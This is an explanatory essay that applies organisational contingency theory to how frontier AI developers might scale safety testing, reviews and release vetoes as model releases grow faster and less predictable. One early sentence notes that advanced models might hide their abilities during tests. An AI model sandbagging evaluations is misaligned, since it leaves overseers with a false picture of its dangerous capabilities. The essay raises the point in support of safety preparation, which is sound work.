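# Matching AI developers' safety processes to the speed and unpredictability of capability progress

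## What would it mean for safety work to match the pace of AI progress?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and plan protections before release. This work takes time and skilled people. How much of it a company needs depends partly on how quickly its models change and how predictable those changes are. Contingency theory, a branch of organisation research that took shape in the 1960s, addresses the general version of this problem. It holds that no structure is best for every organisation, and that performance depends on how well an organisation's structure suits circumstances such as uncertainty.

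If a developer's safety review takes two months and important changes to its model come about twice a year, each review ends well before the next has to begin. If the changes start to come monthly and a single team reviews them one at a time, the team finishes six of the twelve changes that arrive in the first year. For a change that arrives at the start of the twelfth month, the review ends thirteen months later. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each review would still end two months after the change arrived, when two newer versions already exist.

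The case is invented, but release schedules have moved in this direction. Anthropic released three successive versions of its Claude Opus model between February and May 2026, according to the newsletter post *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also judged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026.

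The developer could add process by hiring the second team and perhaps a third, or cut process until a review fits into a month. It could also change the kind of process, for instance by running automated tests on every version and keeping the two-month review for versions whose results look unusual. The right choice depends on the velocity of the changes, meaning how often consequential ones arrive, and on their unpredictability, meaning how little pattern they show and so how poorly anyone can forecast them. Monthly changes that each add a little to a familiar ability are fast but predictable, and a developer might safely handle them with a short standard check. That check is less likely to be enough when monthly changes bring abilities nobody expected.

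Organisation researchers use "fit" for a match between structure and circumstances that helps performance, and "misfit" for a departure from that match. An organisation is underfit if it has less structure than its circumstances call for, and overfit if it has more. (These two terms have unrelated meanings in machine learning.) The two-month review is overfit if most of the time goes on paperwork that never alters a decision, and underfit if the new versions have abilities that its tests do not cover. It could be both at once, which suggests that "how much process?" may be too coarse a question.

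### The parts of anticipatory safety process

An anticipatory safety process is the forecasting, capability testing, safeguard planning, reviews and sign-offs that a developer completes before a danger appears. Many dangerous industries instead developed their current safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give several reasons why this may not work for AI. Some harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no second chance. Abilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, before adequate safeguards exist. Advanced models might hide what they can do during tests, and competition rewards speed. These arguments about what could happen support early preparation, but they don't establish how much is enough.

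Most of the leading developers describe their preparations in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies and finds nine recurring elements. In rough working order, the developer first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the risk would call for new protections. It then tests how close the model is to that threshold. The tests have to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak attempt will understate it. The policy also specifies when tests happen, such as during training, before release or afterwards.

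If the model comes near the threshold, the developer strengthens two kinds of protection. Security measures guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Deployment safeguards keep users from reaching the dangerous abilities. If these protections are not ready, the policy may require the developer to halt the release or development itself. The remaining elements cover how this process is overseen and how the policy is revised as knowledge improves.

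A trigger is the condition that starts a safety assessment, such as a date, a rise in training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), a test result or an incident. In the opening case, the trigger is "an important change". The same review that had been workable became unworkable because important changes began to occur six times as often.

Developers can adopt the parts of a safety process separately. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine deal with the timing of tests and only eight contain conditions for halting development. A developer who wants a faster review therefore has to find out which part is slow. Two months of testing calls for a different remedy than two months of waiting for a committee to meet.

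### Five components of process intensity

Process intensity is how heavy this work is. It has five components, and each can be high while the other four are low. The right-hand column gives invented examples of this.

| Component | What it measures | High on this component alone |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Staff time, expertise and computing that go into each assessment | Ten specialists probe one model for weeks, with no script and no veto |
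| Frequency | How often assessments take place | Automated tests run every night and nobody signs anything |
| Formalisation | The degree to which written rules, procedures and records govern the work | One person fills in a long template in an afternoon |
| Power to block | Whether someone can stop or delay a release because of the result | One officer reads a two-page memo and can refuse the launch |
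| Spare time or capacity | Room in the schedule, and staff whom no planned task has claimed | A reserve team waits for a surprise |

Developers have already begun to speed up one component of safety work without the others. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revised its safety policy in April 2025, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations meant to keep up with "this faster cadence". Experts still carry out slower "deep dives", partly to check that the automated tests measure the right things. The automated tests can therefore run more often without a matching increase in expert reviews. The policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, gives a separate reason for adding work elsewhere, which is that stronger models need safeguards the company can rely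 on, and these take more planning and coordination than measuring capabilities does. Faster releases and more dangerous abilities thus affect different components of safety work, even when one company faces both in the same year.

The components may still rise and fall together in practice, so that a firm with many written rules also has many layers of management and keeps decisions at the top. A similar view was once standard. Researchers who followed the sociologist Max Weber's description of bureaucracy expected several of its features to increase together, but they thought written rules would let lower-level staff make more decisions, because the rules replaced direct supervision.

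*Dimensional research on organization structure* (Wagner, 2021) tested whether the features still go together. The meta-analysis pooled 346 correlations from 155 publications and covered five dimensions: formalisation, standardisation (uniform rules for doing the work), specialisation, decentralisation of decisions, and the number of levels in the hierarchy. A correlation of 1 means two features rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps predict the other. The average correlation, adjusted for sampling and measurement error, was .24 in studies published up to 1997 and .04 in those from 1998 onwards.

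Of the eight correlations between dimensions that could be compared, five weakened, two showed no significant change, and one grew stronger. The correlation between specialisation and levels of hierarchy, for instance, fell from .50 to .16. The one that grew stronger was between standardisation and decentralisation, which went from almost nothing to –.31. In the later studies, then, organisations with more uniform rules tended to have more centralised decisions. The average of .04 overstates the collapse, because four of the later correlations are positive, between .15 and .43, and four are negative, so they partly cancel out.

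Formalisation and decentralisation, the most informative pair for a safety process, had a correlation close to zero in both periods, so how much an organisation writes down barely predicts who makes its decisions. Wagner concludes that the dimensions are now only a list, with no working theory connecting them.

The finding applies only partly to AI developers. Wagner studied whole organisations and excluded research on departments and teams, whereas a few teams often carry out a safety review. Only formalisation appears both in Wagner's list and among the five components of process intensity. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (Kessler, Nixon and Nord, 2017) also found that researchers had measured even the wider field's best-known types of structure inconsistently. This evidence doesn't prove that effort, frequency and the other components vary independently inside an AI company,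 but it is reason enough not to assume that they vary together or to treat "bureaucracy" as a single quantity that a developer can raise or lower.

### Two accounts of how structure should follow change

The types of structure that Kessler and colleagues had in mind come from Burns and Stalker's *The Management of Innovation* (1961), a founding work of contingency theory. A mechanistic structure relies on fixed roles, written rules and hierarchy. The firm divides its work into specialised tasks, gives each post precise duties and methods, and assumes that only the people at the top see the whole. In an organic structure, roles are fluid and the people with the relevant knowledge make the decisions. Staff redefine their tasks as they work together, consult across ranks more than they command, and are not allowed to pass a problem on as somebody else's responsibility.

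Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form changing ones. The mechanistic form depends on detailed job definitions, and separate roles fit together without gaps only if the firm has "rules or traditions of behavior proved over a long time" and an equally fixed task. When conditions keep changing, problems come up that are nobody's job. A design engineer in the book says that when designers hand their work over to production and regard it as finished, faults appear in features the designers had thought unimportant, and the two sides keep blaming each other. If one team trains a model and hands it to a separate safety team, the two could easily end up in the same dispute.

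Members of an organic firm face heavier demands, and many of its managers are anxious and long for clearer definitions. The firm still has seniority, but it is based on expertise. Burns and Stalker treat the two forms as ends of a scale, with many firms in between and some using both at once. They deny that either form is better in all circumstances. Later tests of the theory examine whether firms that follow this advice do better.

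In 1973, the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith offered a more general explanation that brought together the work of Burns and Stalker and several others in terms of information processing (Daft and Lengel, 1986). He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. The wider the gap, the more people must find out and pass on during the work.

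An organisation's rules cover the cases that someone foresaw. Unforeseen cases go up to a manager, which works while they are few. As uncertainty grows, so does the number of exceptions, until managers become a bottleneck. The organisation can then reduce its need for information, either by allowing slack, such as longer schedules or idle capacity, so that a surprise in one place does not disrupt everything else, or by creating self-contained units that have all the skills they need and depend less on others. Alternatively, it can increase its capacity to handle information, with better reporting systems or direct links between departments that bypass the hierarchy. If it does none of these, slack appears anyway, as missed deadlines or lower standards.

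In the opening case, the developer could apply these remedies by leaving more time before release, placing safety testers inside each model team, automating its tests, or letting testers deal directly with the engineers who made the change. If it does none of these, the queue will either delay releases or make reviews less thorough.

The two accounts seem to conflict on whether a developer whose model changes monthly needs a lighter or a heavier safety process. On a simple reading of Burns and Stalker, the developer should lighten its rules, because a detailed procedure will be out of date before anyone has shown that it works. On Galbraith's account, it should scan more for surprises and keep more people and time in reserve.

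Splitting process intensity into five components removes some of the conflict between Galbraith's account and that of Burns and Stalker. Burns and Stalker are mainly concerned with formalisation, while Galbraith's remedies add frequency, effort and spare capacity, so a developer could follow both by shortening its rule book and testing more often. The accounts also start from different circumstances. Galbraith starts from uncertainty, so changes that are frequent but easy to forecast would not call for much extra capacity. Burns and Stalker write about the rate of change and assume that it brings unforeseen problems.

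The power to block a release is harder to reconcile with an organic structure. People in an organic firm settle by consensus who should take the lead, and they value commitment to technical progress and expansion. A safety veto is meant to let one informed person stop a launch that the consensus favours. It is a mechanistic device because it is a fixed right attached to a fixed post, but a firm could have good reason to keep it however fast its technology changes.

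This theory grew out of research on other kinds of organisation, so applying it to AI developers is an inference. No published study appears to have tested whether developers have better safety records when their safety process fits their pace of change. Success also means something different for AI safety, because a firm that adapts well to its market may still impose risks on people outside it. Burns and Stalker treated change in technology and markets as part of the situation a firm had to respond to, whereas an AI developer produces much of the change that its own safety staff must keep up with. It therefore has the option of pacing, which the classic accounts leave aside. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, as Amodei proposed in September 2026.

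## Do organisations perform better when their structure fits their environment?

Researchers have tested contingency theory on factories, hospitals, airlines, brokerages and internet start-ups, and have found conflicting results. The theory predicts that the effect of written rules depends on the environment, so rules that help a firm in a steady market help less, or do harm, in an unsettled one. *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs* (Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings, 2013) describes the environment as a moderator of the link between structure and performance. Part of the difficulty is that a proper test needs firms with different structures in different environments, and some measure of how well each combination does.

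### The founding studies

Burns and Stalker based their conclusions on an industrial policy that tried to move British firms out of traditional products and into new ones that changed rapidly. They compared how managers in about twenty firms divided the work and passed on information, but did not score each firm's structure and relate the scores to profits, as later researchers did. Their finding that the organic form suits changing conditions therefore rests on careful observation of a small group of firms, and other differences between the firms may explain part of it.

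One such difference is who ran the firm. Marshall, a sociologist who reviewed Burns and Stalker's book after more than 25 years of further research, thought its main findings still seemed robust. But Marshall also pointed out that their main explanation for how a firm was managed, the code of conduct its chief executive imposed, appears only towards the end. A capable chief executive might bring about both a flexible structure and good results, and an observer could then mistake the structure for the cause of the results.

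Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared firms in the American chemicals, food and packaging industries. They studied differentiation, which is how far a firm's departments differ from one another in structure and outlook, and integration, which is how well those departments work together. Firms with more uncertain markets and technology had departments that differed more, and these took more effort to coordinate. To function well, firms in uncertain conditions needed a lot of both differentiation and integration.

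The study covered only ten firms, six in plastics and two in each of the more stable industries. Plastics and food also differ in many ways besides uncertainty. Still, the result complicates the advice that a firm should become less formal when its environment changes. A research department can be informal while the production department follows strict procedures, provided that somebody connects the two. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could combine a formal release review with a loosely organised research group. Hiring a separate team of safety specialists, however, would create a coordination problem that the developer would need to put further effort into solving.

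### Weaker support where conditions change

The theory's early success did not last. In 1975 Johannes Pennings studied forty branch offices of an American brokerage. He measured uncertainty partly by how often an office had recently had to modify its activities and how much its number of active customers had changed. Offices whose structure matched their environment did not perform reliably better. But all forty belonged to the same company, so their structures may have been too alike for the effect of a mismatch to show.

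In 1981 Claudia Bird Schoonhoven reported a test of the theory in the operating rooms of 17 hospitals, measuring effectiveness by how patients fared after surgery. The relationship between uncertainty, structure and results was more complicated than the theory implied. Schoonhoven argued that the theory's wording was part of the problem, because words such as "fit" and "appropriate" hid specific mathematical assumptions that nobody had examined.

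Van de Ven and colleagues observe that researchers found support for the theory in relatively simple and stable jobs and organisations, but only limited support in more complex and changing ones. They place the studies by Pennings and by Schoonhoven in the second group. This weakens the case for applying the theory to AI developers, whose work is complex and changes quickly.

The theory may be wrong about organisations in changing industries, but the methods of the time would have produced weak results for them even if it were right. Researchers usually treated fit as a fixed state and measured it once. While a firm in a stable industry looks much the same whenever researchers measure it, one in a changing industry may be halfway through a reorganisation, so that its structure matches last year's conditions and its profits reflect conditions the year before that.

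Researchers also tended to examine one feature of structure at a time. In 1985, Drazin and Van de Ven found no effect on performance when they paired single features of structure with single features of context, but they did find one when they compared whole patterns of features. The components of process intensity may also depend on each other, since frequent tests help little if nobody can act on a bad result.

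Studies of whole patterns have not settled the question, though. In 1993 Doty, Glick and Huber tested whether firms closer to an ideal organisation type are more effective, using two well-known sets of types. They found some evidence for one set and none for the other. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Influence that Different Fit Perspectives Have On Firm Performance* (2008), Pertusa-Ortega, Molina-Azorín and Claver-Cortés examined whether results conflicted because studies had used different types of fit. They compared several types in one study and largely failed to confirm the link between fit and performance.

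The disagreement may also arise because researchers measured different things under the same name. In *Structural Contingency Revisited*, Ellis, Almor and Shenkar collected definitions of uncertainty from tests of the theory published between 1960 and 1991, and from a few earlier landmark works, and sorted them into four groups.

| Source of uncertainty | Examples of what researchers measured |
|---|---|
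| Number of relevant factors | Countries that a firm serves; commercial banks operating in its market |
| Diversity of factors | How much nursing techniques vary between patients; how much customers differ in income and education |
| Connectedness of factors | How far a factory depends on outside customers and suppliers; price competition among makers of similar products |
| Changeability | How well managers can predict competitors' actions; major product changes in the past five years; growth of sales over five years |

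A company that sells the same soap in thirty countries would face high uncertainty by some of these measures, while a developer with a single model that changes every month would face little. Even the measures of changeability are inconsistent. Sales that rise by 10% every year are growing fast but are easy to forecast. Many of the tests therefore can't distinguish how fast an environment changes from how unpredictable it is.

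Ellis and colleagues think that only changeability makes decision makers feel uncertain, and that this feeling leads them to change their organisation's structure more than the environment does. If so, a developer's managers could keep a badly matched safety process for years because the pace of change didn't make them feel uncertain.

Measures of structure also differ between studies, which Kessler and colleagues thought might prevent researchers from consolidating what they know. A test result, whether it supports the theory or not, is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if everyone had used the same measures. Kessler and colleagues also found that researchers had largely neglected what it is like to work in each kind of firm.

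### The price of a misfit

Some of the clearest evidence for the theory comes from 224 small and medium-sized Danish firms. In *Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits*, Burton, Lauridsen and Obel (2002) wrote "if-then" rules for recognising a bad match rather than defining a perfect one. An invented example of such a rule is that if a firm's market is unpredictable and it relies on detailed written procedures, then it has a misfit.

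A contingency misfit is a clash between a firm's structure and its circumstances. A situational misfit is a clash among the circumstances themselves, such as a strategy of constant innovation in a firm whose technology suits mass production. Burton and colleagues used regression, a statistical method for relating one quantity to several others, to compare the firms' return on assets, which is profit relative to the value of what a firm owns. Firms with either or both kinds of misfit had lower returns than firms with neither.

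The researchers had also expected each additional misfit to lower returns further, but it did not. They suggest that a single misfit of any kind may be enough to compromise performance significantly. If so, a firm with three misfits that reformed gradually would gain nothing until it had corrected all three.

Less dramatic explanations are possible. Dividing 224 firms by their number of misfits may leave some groups too small to reveal a moderate difference. A simple count also gives a trivial misfit the same weight as a crippling one. And poor returns may cause misfits as well as result from them, since a struggling firm may be unable to afford a reorganisation. The article's exact estimates are best read with Burton, Lauridsen and Obel's *Erratum* (2003), a one-page correction in the same journal, *Management Science*.

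A much larger study, *Contingency fit, institutional fit, and firm performance* (Volberda, van der Weerdt and colleagues, 2012), suggests that gradual reform can help. It used answers from 3,259 respondents in 1,904 companies across a broad range of industries and sizes. Among firms in "quasi fit", meaning that their match was partial, better fit was associated with better performance. The Danish results suggest instead that performance improves only once fit passes a threshold. The two studies used different samples and definitions of fit, and neither provides strong enough evidence to outweigh the other, so they don't settle whether a developer would benefit from repairing its safety process one part at a time.

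Volberda and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of fit. Contingency fit is a match with the demands of a firm's work and market. Institutional fit is a match with what regulators, professions and other firms regard as the proper way to organise. Both helped to explain performance, but the effect of each depended on the other. Firms with high contingency fit suffered less when they departed from institutional expectations. Firms that already had perfect institutional fit performed slightly worse when they tried to achieve contingency fit as well. A later survey of 200 firms by Fernandez-Giordano, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Stratified View of Institutional Fit*, found that the link between institutional fit and performance differed between technology, structure and culture.

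This distinction could matter for frontier safety frameworks. The twelve policies that METR compared may share so many elements because the developers face the same dangers, or because governments, customers and rival companies have come to expect those elements. If expectations are the main reason, a developer could have a framework that looks proper but suits its own rate of change badly. Volberda and colleagues' result suggests, by analogy, that such a developer might lose a little commercially by correcting the mismatch, and so might leave it in place.

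### Matching the outside at the expense of the inside

An organisation's structure has to suit its environment, but the parts of the structure also have to suit each other. Miller (1992), in *Environmental Fit Versus Internal Fit*, gives an example of how these requirements can conflict. An uncertain environment is supposed to call for both quicker decisions and more authority for highly trained specialists, but these specialists usually prefer to decide slowly, after more analysis.

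Miller tested whether firms can fit their environment and maintain internal fit at the same time. The organisations that best matched environmental uncertainty had the weakest linkages among their structural and process variables. Matching environmental diversity showed no such trade-off. Miller concluded that managers may have to first bring the firm's internal parts into harmony so that it runs smoothly, then disrupt that harmony from time to time to catch up with a changing environment.

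AI developers plausibly face the conflict in Miller's example. Few people know how to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and those who do tend to want more time than a release schedule allows. A developer can give these specialists authority and lose some speed, or overrule them to keep up the pace and lose the benefit of the expertise that an uncertain situation calls for.

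Working in sequence is also harder when change is fast. A firm that has to adjust every five years can work smoothly for long periods between adjustments. In the opening example, where the developer's model changes monthly, staff would face the next disruption before they had settled into the last arrangement. Ellis and colleagues argue that when conditions change too fast for a firm to adopt a new structure, its managers turn to ways of learning that let it adjust continuously. For a safety team, that could mean keeping the same roles and decision rights but revising the tests after every surprise.

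A firm can't always have both internal fit (a consistent structure) and external fit (a structure suited to its environment). In Child's studies of manufacturers and airlines in the 1970s, the firms that performed well kept a consistent structure and gave up some external fit, according to Van de Ven and colleagues. The poorer performers had tried to respond to many outside demands at once and ended up with arrangements that contradicted each other. Van de Ven and colleagues list Miller's results as similar, but Miller mainly found that the two kinds of fit tend to exclude each other under uncertainty, which doesn't establish that consistency is more profitable.

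Child considered a large company in a variable environment. More formal rules would help it manage the internal complexity that comes with size, but the variability is a reason to keep the rules few. A fast-growing AI developer faces both pressures. If Child's results carry over, the developer would do better to choose one coherent approach than to add a procedure for each new demand from regulators, customers and its own researchers. Different approaches may also work equally well. Organisation researchers call this possibility equifinality and have only begun to test it.

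### Young internet firms that gained from structure

Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting burns and stalker*, present the most direct challenge to Burns and Stalker. They studied new internet ventures from 1996 to 2001, a period that included both the industry's boom and its crash. Burns and Stalker's advice should have worked well in one of the most turbulent industries, but the ventures with more formal structure outperformed the more organic ones.

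The researchers found that ventures did better the more clearly their founders' roles were defined (formalisation), the further the founders divided the work between them (specialisation), and the more of their effort went into management (administrative intensity).

Sine and colleagues had predicted this from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's 1965 argument that new organisations suffer from a "liability of newness". Their members have to invent their roles while learning them, often among people they have never worked with. When a customer is angry or a server fails, each founder may assume that somebody else is dealing with it, whereas everyone in an established firm knows whose job it is. Defined roles remove some of this confusion.

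Burns and Stalker's own account helps explain why the organic form would serve a new venture badly. In the organic firms they described, shared beliefs about the firm's values and goals made up for the missing formal structure. A venture in its first year has not had time to develop such beliefs, so if it also lacks defined roles, it has nothing to coordinate people's work.

The result has limits. Defined roles are only part of a mechanistic structure, and a venture could have them and still let its engineers settle technical questions among themselves. Wagner's finding that formalisation barely predicts who makes an organisation's decisions makes this more plausible. Even the most formal start-up in the group may have been more loosely structured than an ordinary electronics manufacturer of the 1950s, so the study doesn't establish that adding more rules would have kept helping. Investors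 may also have given more money to ventures that looked well organised, which could explain some of their success.

Even so, the study is strong evidence against a general rule that firms should reduce their structure when their industry changes quickly. How far it applies to AI developers depends on how closely they resemble those ventures, and no published research appears to have compared the two.

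AI developers resemble start-ups in some respects. The industry is young and turbulent, and much of its safety work has no established profession or agreed method. Anthropic was founded only in 2021. But the leading developers are no longer small groups of founders working out who does what. They have large staffs and established departments, and Google DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. Research from the 1960s and 1970s found that larger organisations tend to be more bureaucratic, so these developers probably have a good deal of formal structure already. Adding more would not have the same effect as it does in a company of ten people.

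An internet venture may be better compared with a developer's safety team than with the whole company. The first frontier safety frameworks appeared in 2023, so the teams that apply them are young even in old companies. Their members may come from biology, computer security and machine learning, with different ideas of what counts as a finished test. If the liability of newness affects such teams as it affects companies, a developer should decide early who runs each test, who interprets the result and who can stop a release. It could still remove rules elsewhere in the company. The argument also implies that defining these roles should help less as the team matures and its members learn each other's work, so it doesn't justify ever more procedure.

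### From commercial performance to safety

Nearly all these studies measure commercial performance. A developer's profit and safety record can improve together, for instance when a test catches a fault that would have driven customers away. But releasing a system early can raise profit and worsen safety, because the developer collects the revenue while people outside the company bear much of the risk.

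Suppose a heavy safety review costs a developer two per cent of its profit each year and prevents a severe accident that would otherwise have a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year. The accident would harm only outsiders. Over five years, a developer that skips the review has about a 97.5 per cent chance of avoiding the accident, and it earns more throughout. Twelve such developers, as many as METR compared, would together have a 74 per cent chance of having no accidents in that time. A researcher who related developers' structures to their profits, as the Danish study did, would conclude that the review was a misfit, which would be correct about profit but could be badly wrong about safety.

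Researchers have also applied the theory to outcomes other than profit. Schoonhoven's hospital study looked at the results of surgery, and Russo and Harrison (2005) set out to test whether companies perform better environmentally when their environmental management fits the rest of the organisation. Such evidence is more relevant to AI safety than evidence about profit. But surgery and pollution produce data all the time, while a catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never, so these studies don't show how an organisation performs against the rarest and worst events.

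The findings about coordination are the most likely to carry over to AI developers, because they depend less on what the organisation is trying to achieve. A company can lose a sale, or an AI developer can release a dangerous model, because specialists found a problem and the people who could fix it never heard about it. Lawrence and Lorsch's point that more specialised departments need more effort to coordinate them should therefore apply to safety teams, as should Stinchcombe's point about undefined roles in new groups.

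Findings about the best amount of structure are much harder to apply to AI safety processes. When a safeguard costs the company money and mostly protects other people, the most profitable amount of it will usually be less than the safest amount. A study that found heavy review to be unprofitable would therefore not make a good case for lighter review. Sine and colleagues' finding that some formal structure is profitable is more useful, because it suggests that a young team might adopt that structure without giving up profit. The team would still have to check that the structure made its work safer, since clear roles can also help a company release a dangerous product sooner.

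Managers of commercial firms can also notice a mistake when profits fall, but they may get no such warning about safety. Lex Donaldson, one of contingency theory's main defenders, describes a cycle in which a firm falls out of fit, performs worse, and changes its structure to regain fit. In the invented example, a developer that skipped the review would most likely see five years of higher profits and no accidents, so its managers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

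## Is AI progress fast, unpredictable or both, and why does the difference matter?

Many tests of contingency theory can't separate the speed of change from its unpredictability, partly because the two often occur in the same industries. *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) used a computer model to vary one while holding the other constant. It found that speed made no difference to the best amount of structure, whereas unpredictability lowered it.

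If the result applies to AI developers, how many rules they should have depends more on whether the next model's abilities will resemble the last one's than on how quickly new models arrive. Faster releases alone would not be a reason to have fewer rules.

### A simulated firm and its rules

The model treats a firm's environment as a stream of opportunities, such as new products or acquisitions. Each opportunity has ten features, each either 1 or 0, so one might be 0110101010. The firm responds with a rule that also has ten positions. Some positions fix an action in advance as 1 or 0. The others are question marks, where the firm improvises by picking 1 or 0 with equal probability. The amount of structure is the number of fixed positions, so the rule 0?1?10???0 has a structure of five.

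Suppose the firm applies this rule and, after improvising, ends up with the actions 0111100110. Seven of its ten actions match the opportunity. The firm captures the opportunity and earns its value if six correct actions are required, but earns nothing if eight are. Every action also uses up attention, and improvised actions use more than fixed ones. Once the firm has used up its attention for a period, it can't act again until the next one. Davis and colleagues ran the model for 200 periods per run, added up the value the firm captured, and averaged the totals over 30 or 50 runs.

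In the basic runs, the best rules fixed three actions out of ten. Performance fell with more or fewer fixed actions, but more steeply with fewer. The researchers' explanation is that a firm with many fixed actions suits fewer opportunities but needs less attention for each one, so it can attempt more of them.

They then varied four features of the environment, one at a time.

| Feature | What it means in the model | Best amount of structure when it rises | Other effects when it rises |
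|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | How often new opportunities arrive | Unchanged | Better performance at every amount of structure |
| Complexity | How many of the ten actions have to be right | Unchanged | Worse performance |
| Ambiguity | The share of an opportunity's features that the firm misperceives | Unchanged | A lower peak, but more structures that do about equally well |
| Unpredictability | How little pattern the 1s and 0s show | Lower | Fewer structures that do well |

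The measure of unpredictability, U = −Σ p log₂ p, comes from information theory. The sum is over the probabilities p of a 1 and of a 0. If 80% of features are 1s, U is 0.72, which was the researchers' "low" setting. If 1s and 0s are equally likely, U reaches its maximum of 1.

The model assumes that managers adjust their rules to whatever pattern exists, so the rules contain 1s and 0s in the same proportions as the stream. With an 80/20 split, a fixed action therefore matches 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an improvised one matches only half the time. With an even split, both match half the time. The fixed action still saves attention, but it commits the firm in advance to an action that may not fit.

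Unpredictability also made choosing the wrong amount of structure more harmful to performance. When unpredictability was low, a wide range of structures performed about equally well, but when it was high, performance fell sharply on both sides of a narrow peak. Extra structure eliminated the largest mistakes in predictable conditions, but in unpredictable ones firms made some very large mistakes however much structure they had. This suggests that when dangers follow no pattern, a safety team can't prevent big errors by adding or removing rules.

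### The formula for the best amount of structure

Davis and colleagues also wrote a formula that expresses the same logic, although they did not derive it from the simulation. With x as the amount of structure, efficiency is ln(x), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Flexibility is 1/x, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm needs both, so they multiply the two to get ln(x)/x. Unpredictability, u, comes in twice. It brings more varied opportunities, which a flexible firm can partly capture, and this adds ln(u)/x. It also makes every opportunity harder to capture, which divides the whole by u. The result is:

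P = ln(ux) / (ux)

Performance peaks where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when ln(ux) = 1. The best amount of structure is therefore x = e/u, where e is about 2.72, so it halves if unpredictability doubles.

A firm with k times the best amount of structure achieves (1 + ln k)/k of peak performance. With half the best amount, it achieves about 61%, and with double, about 85%. A firm with too much structure would fall to 61% only at almost four times the best amount. Below about 37% of the best amount, the formula gives negative performance.

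These percentages illustrate the asymmetry but do not estimate it for any real organisation. Nobody has calibrated u to an industry, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many rules it should have. The numbers also depend on the functions the researchers chose. They tried others, including straight lines, which did not reproduce the simulation's results.

Even the chosen functions reproduce only some of the results. The formula's peak is always 1/e, however large u is, whereas simulated firms captured fewer opportunities when conditions were unpredictable. The range also narrows only in absolute terms as u rises. Amounts of structure between half and double the best amount run from 1.4 to 5.4 when u is 1, and from 0.7 to 2.7 when u is 2, but a firm that misses the best amount by a given proportion loses the same share of the peak in both cases.

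### What the model leaves out

A firm in the model loses nothing when it misses an opportunity, and a failed attempt uses up only attention. Performance is a sum of gains, so the model leaves out catastrophic and irreversible losses.

This particularly affects the result about velocity. A faster stream of opportunities helps the simulated firm because it has more to choose from and can ignore the rest, but a safety team can't ignore a new model that may be dangerous. In the opening example, monthly changes left a single team with a growing queue, and changing the rules would have shortened it only if that also made each review quicker. Higher velocity may therefore increase the staff, computing and spare time a developer needs without changing the best number of rules. The simulation doesn't include those resources, since rules are its only form of structure, and it has nothing that corresponds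 to a safety officer's power to block a release.

The definition of unpredictability carries over to AI better. The best amount of structure falls when it is harder to predict what kind of opportunity will arrive. Irregular timing doesn't explain this effect, because opportunities arrive at random moments in every run. By analogy, a developer could write detailed procedures without knowing when the next big advance in its models' hacking ability will come. It would have more trouble if it didn't know whether the next advance would be in hacking, in biology or in something for which it has no test.

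Davis and colleagues mention nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where managers need to minimise mistakes. They argue that in predictable environments, such organisations can have very extensive structure and lose little performance. Whether an AI developer could copy a nuclear plant's procedures and lose similarly little performance therefore depends on how predictable AI is.

### Fast decisions in two industries

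Two well-known field studies seem to disagree about how managers should decide when conditions change quickly. Fredrickson and Mitchell (1984), in *Strategic Decision Processes*, studied firms in the forest products industry, whose environment was unstable. They found that firms with more comprehensive decision processes, meaning those that tried to gather information and analyse their options more exhaustively before a major decision, performed worse. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms and found that the fast deciders used more information, considered more alternatives and performed better than the slow ones.

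The findings are compatible if the kind of information matters more than the amount. Eisenhardt's fast teams closely followed current figures on their own operations and relied less on forecasts. They compared several options at once, which showed them each option's weaknesses sooner than studying one option at length would have. They also asked everyone for advice but gave the most weight to one or two experienced colleagues. An exhaustive analysis of a sawmill's future markets, by contrast, may be out of date by the time it is finished if the industry is unstable.

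For an AI developer, automated tests on every version of a model would be the nearest equivalent to those current figures, and a long forecast of what the next model might do would be the nearest equivalent to the exhaustive analysis. The comparison is only suggestive, because eight firms are a small sample, both studies measured commercial success, and firms that were already doing well may have found it easier to decide quickly. The studies also don't separate speed from unpredictability. Davis and colleagues, including Eisenhardt, say that the word "velocity" in the 1989 study covered a mixture of velocity, unpredictability and ambiguity.

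### How fast AI is progressing

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the time horizon, the best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing. METR gives models over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models are usually several times faster than people.

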